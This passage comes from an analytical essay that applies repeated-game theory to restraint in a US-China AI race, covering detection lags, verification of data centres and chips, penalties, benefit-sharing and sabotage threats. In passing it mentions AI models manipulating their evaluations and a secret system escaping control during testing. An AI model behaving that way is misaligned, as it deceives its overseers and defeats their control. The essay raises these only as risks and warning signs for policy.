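The fraction divides the gain from breaking restraint by what a racing bloc loses when its rival starts racing too. The loss a bloc would suffer by stopping while its rival races is not in the fraction, but it makes the threat believable. Once one bloc races, the other does best to race as well, so it would carry out the punishment.

This is a simple case of the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a strong version for endlessly repeated games. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain any pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided the game can produce that pair and each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. The players would also want to carry out the punishments that support the equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem needs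 an extra condition on the payoffs.

In the running example, a bloc can always secure 50 by racing, so the theorem covers every feasible pair of average payoffs in which both are above 50. In one such arrangement, Bloc 2 always holds back while Bloc 1 races in every third round, so Bloc 1 averages 62 and Bloc 2 about 51.3. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that patient blocs could sustain restraint, but not that they will or that the terms will be fair.

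The punishment does not have to last forever. If both blocs race for one round after a breach and then go back to holding back, the bloc that cheated gains 6 and loses 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. Two rounds of racing lower the requirement to about 0.42, not far above the 0.375 for permanent racing. A short punishment is safer if blocs can misread each other, because under the grim trigger one false alarm would end restraint for good. Both blocs would be better off forgiving a breach at once, but a bloc that expects this has no reason to keep its promise.

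### What a known last round does

Suppose both blocs know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can threaten to punish the other later, so both race. In the ninth, both know they will race in the tenth whatever happens, so holding back can't secure later restraint, and they race then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the only equilibrium has both sides racing in every round.

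Fudenberg and Maskin add that, in both anecdotes and experiments, people often cooperate anyway when there are many rounds. They give two ways theory can accommodate this.

The game may have more than one equilibrium. If c is 25, the blocs are in a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, so restraint does not unravel from the end. A deadline undermines restraint in the prisoner's dilemma because restraint there depends entirely on the threat of renewed racing.

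The other is a small doubt about the rival. Suppose a bloc thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival will follow the grim trigger to the end, even when racing would give it a higher payoff. With N rounds left and no discounting, a bloc that races now gets at most 66 + 50(N − 1). If it holds back until its rival races, it has a 5 percent chance of getting 60 in every round. In the other 95 percent of cases, the worst outcome is that the rival races immediately, and the bloc gets 34 once and 50 in each later round. Holding back has the higher expected payoff if 0.5N exceeds 31.2, which is true with 63 or more rounds left, so restraint would break down only closer to the end.

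Whether an AI race has that many rounds depends on how long a round lasts. A round has to be long enough for a bloc to notice a breach and respond to it. If that takes a month, 63 rounds last a little over five years, but if it takes six months, they last more than thirty.

The unravelling also requires both sides to know when the game will end. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies players who each privately know a date by which the game must be over. These players can sustain cooperation even when their dates are so strongly correlated that the end is arbitrarily close to common knowledge. Two governments with separate estimates of when AGI will arrive are in a roughly similar position.

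### When AGI can end the game in any round

The race would end when AGI arrives, but nobody can know in advance when that will be. Abraham and colleagues add this uncertainty to their model by having the two countries choose a pace again in each round. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives in that round, the countries receive the one-shot payoffs, and the game ends. Otherwise, with probability p, each country receives an interim payoff from ordinary progress in AI, and they play another round.

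Repeating the game makes restraint easier to sustain only if countries can react to what the other has done. In the version the RAND researchers call "historyless", each country picks one pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. If the interim payoffs are the same at either pace, the outcome depends only on whether k is larger than c, as in the one-shot game.

Suppose both follow the grim trigger, and interim payoffs are again equal. A country that breaks restraint has a chance of 1 − p that AGI arrives before its rival reacts. In that case it gains k − c. Otherwise both race until AGI arrives, and the country loses c compared with continued restraint. The expected gain from a breach is

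(1 − p)(k − c) − pc = (1 − p)k − c,

so restraint holds if c is greater than (1 − p)k.

In the running example, k is 16 and c is 10, and restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 62.5 percent. A breach lowers a bloc's expected payoff by 6.8 if that chance is 20 percent, and raises it by 2 if the chance is 75 percent. The one-shot game is the extreme case in which AGI is certain to arrive in the current round. The chance of another round, p, replaces patience in the earlier calculation, so it must also exceed 0.375.

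If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in any given year, the threat of renewed racing can hold restraint in place only if a bloc can discover a breach and respond within about 17 months. Restraint therefore holds if this takes a year. If it takes two years, the chance that AGI comes first is 75 percent, and the threat fails.

Interim payoffs can mean that a distant AGI does not favor restraint. Suppose that a round without AGI is worth 2 to a bloc that holds back, 3 to each bloc if both race, and 4 to a bloc that races alone. The grim trigger then works only if the chance of AGI in the next round is between about 12 and 54 percent. Above that range, a bloc that cheats is too likely to win before its rival reacts. Below it, the blocs expect so many rounds of extra income from racing that the threat of mutual racing no longer deters them. Under about 9 percent, both would prefer mutual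 racing to mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues accordingly find that a high p secures cooperation if mutual restraint is worth more than mutual racing in the meantime. That depends partly on whether customers reward reliable systems more than early ones.

### As AGI comes nearer

Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI in each round, fixed, and list this among the limitations of their model. Most people who worry about a race expect that chance to rise as research advances. If it passes 62.5 percent and stays above that level, the threat of renewed racing can no longer sustain restraint, and both blocs race from then on.

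If both blocs know when the chance will pass that level for good, each knows that racing will begin then whatever it does now. A breach in the round before would therefore bring no further punishment, so both race in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. Restraint can fail this way even though neither bloc knows which round will be the last, so governments could lose the benefit of the threat long before AGI was close.

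Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero. For an important class of these games, they find the exact condition on how it falls that allows equilibria other than repeating the one-shot outcome. So the falling chance does not rule out cooperation in every game, though it does in the RAND model because a bloc has only two speeds. If blocs could relax their restraint in small steps, the temptation to cheat might shrink along with the threat of renewed racing.

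The RAND model also makes restraint easier to sustain by assuming that a bloc that races alone for a round without reaching AGI keeps no advantage. Once its rival races too, each again has an even chance of coming first. In reality, the bloc that raced first would probably still have better models and more chips. If this gave it a 60 percent chance of coming first, its expected payoff under punishment would be 58, compared with 60 from restraint. Breaking restraint would then be worthwhile if the chance of AGI in the next round exceeded 25 percent, instead of 62.5 percent.

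### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models a race in which leads do last. The race has two firms and no final prize. At any moment, each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past progress. Safety research and institutions can cope with capabilities up to a threshold, which rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

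There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a rate, or hazard, that depends on how far capabilities exceed the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold rises to their level.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

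exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α is greater than β.

A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. Each can show restraint by developing at speed g, which keeps pace with safety, or it can race.

Danger usually grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the safety threshold the same value to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does. They compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

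When both firms speed up from g to 1, a firm's own extra progress adds (1 − g)α to the growth rate of its profits, and its rival's extra progress subtracts (1 − g)β. The lower cutoff is the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and both firms prefer racing together to keeping pace together. A firm that starts level with its rival can also guarantee itself at least the payoff from racing together if it races, whatever its rival does. In this case, firms that respond only to current capabilities and safety do not keep pace forever in any equilibrium. If they also discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only equilibrium outcome, even when strategies can depend on the whole history.

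A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth and gets no relief, because its rival keeps advancing. This loss sets the upper cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, the danger is great enough to make joint restraint worthwhile, but too small to make a firm slow down against a rival that always races. In this range, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose two firms start level with each other and at the safety threshold, and each must choose one speed and keep it forever. The table shows each firm's payoff per unit of initial profit, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

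| | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 0.556 | 0.417 | 0.370 |
| Both keep pace with safety (R) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both race (P) | 0.435 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| Keep pace alone (S) | 0.303 | 0.256 | 0.238 |
| Game if firms choose only once | deadlock | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

The three regions therefore correspond to familiar games. Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in a deadlock. Between the cutoffs, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and keeping pace would fail if they could not react to each other.

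The grim trigger works throughout this middle region because a breach that is seen at once brings no head start. The rival speeds up at the same moment, so the cheat gets 0.345 instead of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can keep pace forever in equilibrium if and only if each prefers this to mutual racing at every stage. So if two blocs could watch each other continuously, the threat of renewed racing would be enough to sustain restraint whenever both preferred it to mutual racing.

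Above the upper cutoff, a firm would not want to race even if its rival kept pace unconditionally, so restraint needs no threat. Racing in every situation also stops being an equilibrium, but only because a firm that is ahead of its rival and at the safety threshold gains by slowing down briefly, even against a rival that always races. Slowing removes all danger for a while, since the rival is still at a safe level. Two firms that are level with each other cannot do this, because if one slows, the other carries the frontier into danger anyway. The same obstacle keeps mutual racing stable in the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, however large c becomes.

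Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because keeping pace means giving up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3, which previously left only racing, is now in the middle region, and a hazard of 0.9 is well above it. Greater patience also helps if the danger grows during a race, since patient firms give more weight to the worse risks that come later. But when the hazard rises in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead of safety, racing may remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

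### Why one side rarely slows first

In the middle region, a leader's gain from slowing depends on what its rival does next. In the Fudenberg and Koh example described earlier, a leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down before both race and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the lead is 0.1, so a leader that slows to half speed gets only 0.2 units of time in safety before its rival catches up.

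If both keep pace after the rival draws level, the leader's payoff from slowing rises to about 0.370. The leader's first move is the same in either case, so a government that sees only this move can't tell whether it was wise.

A large lead makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead prefers to race forever, even if the rival would then cooperate, because waiting would mean giving up too much for too long.

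Restraint is also hard to restore after a race has begun. Two firms with equal capabilities will pause to let safety catch up only if their capabilities are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Racing carries them past that point in about 0.12 units of time, after which both do better to keep racing. A threat to race for a limited period and then return to restraint may therefore be impossible to carry out as promised.

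### Breaches that stay hidden

Companies and governments can train a powerful model and keep it to themselves. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed lag, L, and that these capabilities become visible, earn profits and create danger only once deployed. A firm that starts racing in secret can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The rival then races too, but it never catches up because neither firm can exceed full speed.

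If the hazard is constant, their formula for the cheat's payoff simplifies to

T − (T − P)e^(−L/T).

With no lag, this is P, the payoff from mutual racing. With a very long lag, it approaches T, the payoff from racing against a rival that never reacts. Restraint survives as long as the cheat's payoff is no higher than R, so the longest tolerable lag is

L* = T × ln[(T − P)/(T − R)].

The fraction is the repeated prisoner's dilemma fraction turned upside down. In that game, a bloc had to care enough about the future for the punishment to outweigh the gain from cheating, whereas here enough of the punishment has to remain after the lag.

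With a hazard of 0.9, T − P is about 0.0718 and T − R is about 0.0167. The limit L* is then about 0.61 units of time. By that point, a cheat would be about 0.3 ahead, and its profits would be 36 percent higher than if its rival had kept level. The limit changes quickly with the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which restraint holds (L*) |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
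| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Detection matters most when the danger is only moderately greater than the benefit of speed. At a hazard of 0.6, restraint can survive a detection lag only one-seventh as long as it can at 0.9. If the hazard is too low, no amount of openness will produce restraint, because the firms do not want to hold back. If it is high enough, restraint can hold however long a breach would stay hidden. But even then, it remains an equilibrium at every lag for all the firms to race from the start.

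The model's time units have no set length in years. With a hazard of 0.9, a race lasts 1.11 units on average before disaster, and L* is about 55 percent of that time. If the average were ten years, blocs could tolerate a seemingly comfortable lag of about five and a half years. But on that scale the firms would discount future profits at 33 percent a year, and halving that rate would raise L* to 1.41 units, or nearly 13 years. The numbers are useful for comparing cases, but they are not a timetable for inspections.

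Fudenberg and Koh show why disclosure before deployment is valuable, and suggest that firms could benefit from committing to it, for example by admitting outside evaluators who track internal research. How blocs might detect hidden development is a separate problem.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and say in a footnote only that they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Several features of the model affect whether they do.

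The model's most important omission is the possibility of winning outright: a head start raises a firm's profits but never lets it defeat its rival. If a large enough lead let one bloc disarm the other, the threat of renewed racing would no longer deter a bloc that had reached it. Restraint would then depend on detecting a cheat before it gained that lead, and the tolerable detection lag could be much shorter than L*. The RAND model, in which AGI ends the game, is closer in this respect to what many governments fear.

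States may also gain from a system before its existence becomes public. An intelligence agency could use a secret system to break into networks, but the system could also escape control during testing. The game-theoretic model leaves out both the benefits and the dangers of hidden capabilities during this lag. The benefits would make cheating more attractive, and the dangers would make it less so.

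Other simplifications in the model make restraint look harder than it might be. Firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society. A government that cares whether its citizens survive should count much more of that harm than a firm does. The model also has the safety threshold advancing at the same speed, g, whatever the firms do. If slower development freed researchers to work on safety, g would rise and both cutoffs would fall.

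The model also assumes that both sides know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. The threat of a renewed race works only if both sides regard the race as a punishment. If one government puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the second prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the threat does not deter it.

### If a stop cannot be reversed

Some forms of restraint, such as dismantling data centres, would be hard to undo. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. Such a firm cannot threaten to resume racing, so it can only hope that its rival will see that it has stopped and do the same.

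If each firm immediately sees what the other does, the threat of renewed racing is enough to end the race at a definite point. Once capabilities reach the level at which a firm would stop if its rival's progress were frozen, whichever firm stops first can be sure that the other will stop too, so neither goes further. The firms may stop earlier, but the leader never stops before the point at which a firm with no active competitor would.

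Delay in learning of a stop weakens this reasoning. In one example, a stop by both firms is worth 10 times current profit, while endless racing is worth only about 1.18 times. But if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall further behind while the danger continued.

Doubts about the rival make things worse, and faster news does not always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that otherwise it will never stop. With the same payoffs, the outcome depends on the average delay:

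- Above about 2.3 units of time, two rational firms can both stop on an agreed date.
- Between about 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Below about 0.56, a firm is willing to stop first, and the race can end again.

When firms learn of each other's actions at a moderate speed, each loses little by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so neither stops. Waiting is too dangerous if they learn more slowly, and if they learn faster, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

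Being able to resume racing makes it less risky for a bloc to stop first, because it can start again if its rival does not follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support an earlier stop, but could also keep firms racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped for good.

Restraint is harder to achieve if the danger outlasts the race. Suppose each advance permanently adds to the risk of disaster, even if no one goes further. A firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year is considering another advance, which would raise its profits by 10 percent and the yearly risk by one percentage point. If the yearly risk is already 3 percent, the added risk would cut the value of the firm's future by about 11.1 percent, which outweighs the extra profit, so the firm stops. If the risk is already 8 percent, the cut is only about 7.1 percent, and the firm goes on.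 Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A bloc that thinks its future is already in serious doubt likewise has less reason to fear a renewed race.

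## Changing the payoffs: verification, penalties, shared benefits and sabotage

A bloc that punishes a cheat by racing also harms itself, and the threat fails if the cheat no longer fears a race. Governments can also change the payoffs directly, by lowering the payoff from racing or raising the payoff from restraint. In the running example, a bloc gains 6 by breaking mutual restraint and loses 16 by stopping alone. A measure has to outweigh that gain of 6 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and that loss of 16 to remove the racing equilibrium.

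### How large a penalty has to be

The expected penalty for racing is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the expected penalty is above 6, a bloc does better to hold back when its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If it is above 16 and applies even when both blocs race, holding back is a bloc's best choice whatever its rival does, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

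Halving the chance of detection doubles the penalty needed to make mutual restraint stable. The penalty must exceed 12 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and 24 if they catch a quarter. False alarms also raise the penalty needed. If inspectors catch half of all breaches but also accuse an innocent bloc 10 percent of the time, racing adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of punishment, and the penalty must exceed 15.

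The threshold of 16 is harder to meet than the threshold of 6, both because it is larger and because penalties are hard to enforce once both blocs are racing. A treaty tends to lapse after both sides have broken it, and a bloc that is racing has little standing to punish another for racing. If the penalty falls only on a bloc that races alone, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however heavy the penalty is. A heavier penalty still helps, because a bloc then needs less confidence in its rival's restraint before it holds back.

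| Expected penalty | Confidence needed if only a lone racer pays | Confidence needed if every racer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 80% |
| 12 | 73% | 40% |
| 16 | 62% | 0% |
| 24 | 47% | 0% |

Even if nobody can fine a superpower, a penalty can consist of losing a benefit that compliance brings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let a country keep running existing AI services on its chips as long as supervisors can confirm that it isn't using the chips for prohibited training. The drafters describe this as an incentive to join. It would also give a member something to lose, provided that the other members could take it away.

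Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and proposes making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is rational. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs rather than on a permanent speed limit. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models becoming better at manipulating their evaluations. If the signs appeared before safeguards were ready, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development.

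An agreement of this kind requires restraint only when the danger, c, is high, which is when a bloc has least to gain by cheating. With c at 25 and k at 16, a bloc would keep to mutual restraint without any penalty. But some of Wagman's warning signs also indicate that speed is becoming more valuable. If AI's growing role in research raised k to 32, as in the earlier example of a promise that honest governments could not make, the expected penalty would have to exceed 7 even with c at 25.

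### What inspection can and cannot do

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, inspection without a penalty changes nothing, because a bloc that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 6 by racing. In a stag hunt, inspection alone can be enough to make a bloc hold back. With c at 25, the bloc needs to be 64 percent sure that its rival is holding back too. If it starts at 50 percent, and an inspection would catch a racing rival 60 percent of the time and never accuse an innocent one, a clean result raises its confidence to 71 percent. From the same starting point, any such inspection that catches more than about 44 percent of racers would raise its confidence above the 64 percent it needs.

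Inspection also limits how fast a cheat can go, because a bloc that has to hide its work can't use its largest data centres. In the RAND model behind the running example, a bloc that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of coming first. If a secret racer could lower that chance only to 40 percent, k would be 8 rather than 16, and with c still at 10, cheating would leave the racer worse off even without a penalty. This assumes that a small secret project is as dangerous as a large open one. If the danger shrank in the same proportion as the advantage, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma, though with less at stake.

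### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most detailed assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing power needed, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. They then asked which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

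| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
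| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Mutual restraint depends mainly on the fifth row. A pact to slow AI development would have to cover what data centres compute, which states cannot reliably see from outside. The last row covers the subject on which Washington and Beijing have come closest to agreeing. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping said that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but they did not explain how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

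For data centres, the central problem is that a state must show what its computers did without giving away its secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that would come close to this:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix the data and code in use without revealing them.
2. The operator later loads the data and code into a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together. The commitments prove that nothing has changed.
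3. The other side runs its tests there. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Alternatively, engineers could put special devices into the network equipment. Designing, building and installing these might take as little as several months, although Harack and colleagues say the difficulty and cost at scale remain unclear. Adding new mechanisms to the chips themselves would take several years, and neither side could fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

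The five years start when states begin serious work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts verification methods into those based on oversight, on technical proof and on infrastructure. It finds that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing.

Some of the preparation has to start before there is a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now, because those already sold lack sophisticated built-in controls. It also advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where governments would be most reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors.

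### The data centre nobody declared

All of this works only for data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: supervising known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, but they consider the first two tasks technically manageable. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a known facility, and governments could track or even halt the production of advanced AI chips because so few companies can make them.

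Their estimates use the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, as their unit. A facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container.

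These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, inspectors cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

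How much a hidden site matters depends on how much computation a treaty allows for training. The strictest of four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest would allow up to 10²⁷. If an H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would exceed the strictest limit in three days but would need about eight years to exceed the loosest. A site with 100,000 would need nine or ten months. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, so any limit would have to fall over time, and smaller sites would then matter.

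Supporters of verification can reply that deterrence does not require certain detection. If the harshest available penalty lowers a racer's payoff by 20, inspectors need to catch only 30 percent of lone racers to make restraint stable in the running example. They would need to catch 80 percent to remove the racing equilibrium, and that rate looks unattainable for small sites. Whistleblowers and spies could make detection more likely at larger sites, which employ more people. Detection also has to come within the limit on delay that applies to any threat of renewed racing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation, and unless that is settled, the expected penalty is zero.

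### Making second place worth more

Blocs race partly because second place is so much worse than first. In the running example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 60 would halve the first-mover advantage. This would lower k to 8 and turn the game into a stag hunt, as in the earlier case of a less certain prize.

How blocs share the benefits of AI matters as much as how much they share. Some of the benefits are like knowledge, which a winner can share and still have, while others are like money, which it must give up to share. Blocs could also promise to share regardless of what happens, or only if both have held back from racing.

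| Arrangement | Race alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Second place is worth 60 whatever happens | 78 | 80 | 70 | 62 | stag hunt |
| Second place is worth 60 only if both held back | 66 | 80 | 50 | 34 | stag hunt |
| Winner hands over 20 whatever happens | 58 | 60 | 50 | 42 | stag hunt |
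| Winner hands over 20 only if both held back | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | prisoner's dilemma |

When sharing creates extra value, it works better if a bloc that cheats forfeits its share. A bloc then needs to be only 53 percent sure of its rival's restraint, compared with 80 percent if the sharing is unconditional. When sharing only transfers value from one bloc to the other, the same condition leaves the game as it would be with no transfer, because a bloc that expects to win by cheating also escapes the payment.

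The main objection is that the winner may not keep its promise to share. If it can dominate everyone else, nothing obliges it to. In the fourth arrangement, the game is a stag hunt only if each bloc believes the winner is more than 75 percent likely to share.

### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), proposes addressing this problem by sharing technology during the race instead of promising money after it. In their model, a leader and a laggard each build up knowledge over time, and either may reach transformative AI first. New technologies may cause accidents that hurt both. The leader can offer some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the riskiest kind of technology.

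Paying the laggard to stop racing fails in this setting, whether the leader pays at once or over time. A laggard that receives a lump sum can keep racing anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's research and mistakes.

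The deal depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. The laggard won't give up the race if the gap is small enough to leave it a good chance of winning, and the leader has no need for a deal if the gap is too large. Stafford and Trager find that both limits apply when the rewards of winning are high. When near-term advances bring little benefit, it can be enough for the laggard to be far behind. We can't use this result to judge whether the present gap between the United States and China is the right size, because the model measures the gap in units of knowledge that nobody knows how to count.

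The bargain also doesn't require perfect monitoring, because a leader that hides its discoveries from the laggard usually can't sell products based on them and so loses revenue.

Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Other causes contributed, including the protection some states get from nuclear-armed allies. Critics argue that civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

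The same criticism is stronger for AI. A power station and a bomb are different objects, even if they use related materials, but a model that speeds up medical research may also speed up weapons research or the development of the next model. Stafford and Trager reply that the leader keeps its side of the deal because the laggard is able to race. This helps only while the laggard doesn't race, so the leader still needs some way to check that it isn't racing. Harack and colleagues note that agreements to transfer technology depend mainly on whether the receiving state can show that it won't misuse what it gets.

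### Promising not to use a victory

A leading state could also make second place more bearable by showing that it would not use its lead to threaten others' survival. Patell and Guest call this policy restraint, but they mean restraint in how a state uses AI, not in how fast it develops it. Suppose China thinks second place would be worth 60 if the United States left it alone and −20 if the United States tried to destroy its government. If China considers the two equally likely, second place is worth 20, as in the running example. Once China is more than 87.5 percent sure that the United States would leave it alone, second place is worth more than 50, and China no longer gains by breaking mutual restraint. The United States would need similar confidence in China.

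Promises alone will not create that much confidence, because a state's aims and power can change. Patell and Guest therefore distinguish signals, which leave a state worse off if it breaks a promise, from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make breaking it difficult or impossible. The measures they list include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour, using hardware to prevent models from gaining certain abilities, and setting rules about who in government may use the systems. They call some of the potentially stronger mechanisms speculative because these rely partly on technology that does not exist.

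Patell and Guest disagree with critics who call this an undue concession to an adversary. They argue that the United States would benefit too, because a rival that fears for its survival may start a war to prevent an American victory. At times during the Cold War, the United States shaped its nuclear forces to make the balance more stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Another difficulty is that China would have to believe promises about companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

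### Threatening trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle trade with China to obtain a mutual agreement to slow AI development.

A threat against one side can produce mutual restraint only if something also restrains the side making the threat. Suppose the United States threatens China with a trade loss of 20 if it races, and nothing else changes. China then does better by holding back, whatever the United States does. But the United States faces no penalty, so it still does best by racing. The equilibrium gives 66 to the United States and 34 to China, the kind of result that Goldstein and Salib say China would refuse.

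The threat is more useful for getting an unequal agreement signed. Suppose China thinks it has an even chance of winning an open race, but only a 30 percent chance under an agreement that preserves an American lead. The agreement is then worth 44 to China and the race 50, so China would sign only if it expected to lose more than 6 in trade by refusing. China would also sign without any threat if better terms gave it more than a 37.5 percent chance of winning. In either case, both sides would still need a reason to comply after signing.

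A former American arms control official objects in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or keep them. Supporters of trade threats can answer that China's willingness depends on what happens if it refuses, which the threat is meant to change. But restricting trade would also hurt American companies and invite retaliation, so China may doubt that Washington would carry out the threat, or keep the restrictions in place for years.

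The United States can't make full use of chip controls both to slow China down and to bargain for restraint. If it enforces them strictly, it has nothing to offer in return for restraint, and if it offers to relax them, it gives up some of its lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as facing a choice between a transactional approach and robust enforcement. In September, Washington kept chip controls out of the talks in which it proposed an AI incident alert system (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

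### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can already deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Attacks could range from covertly degrading a model's training to physically damaging data centres. Because each side knows that the other would respond this way, neither should try to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and prefer it to a voluntary moratorium.

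In the running example, the threat lowers the payoff from racing alone. Suppose a successful attack reverses the two blocs' positions, so that the racer falls from 66 to 34 and the attacker rises from 34 to 66. If the racer expects an attack, a 19 percent chance of its success makes mutual restraint the better choice.

The condition for attacking is stricter, because the attacker could race instead and get 50. An attack is worth more than that only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the attack also carries a 5 percent chance of a war in which each side would lose 200, the required chance of success rises to 81 percent. That risk of war would be enough by itself to deter the racer if the racer believed the threat, but it also makes the threat less believable because the attacker has less reason to carry it out.

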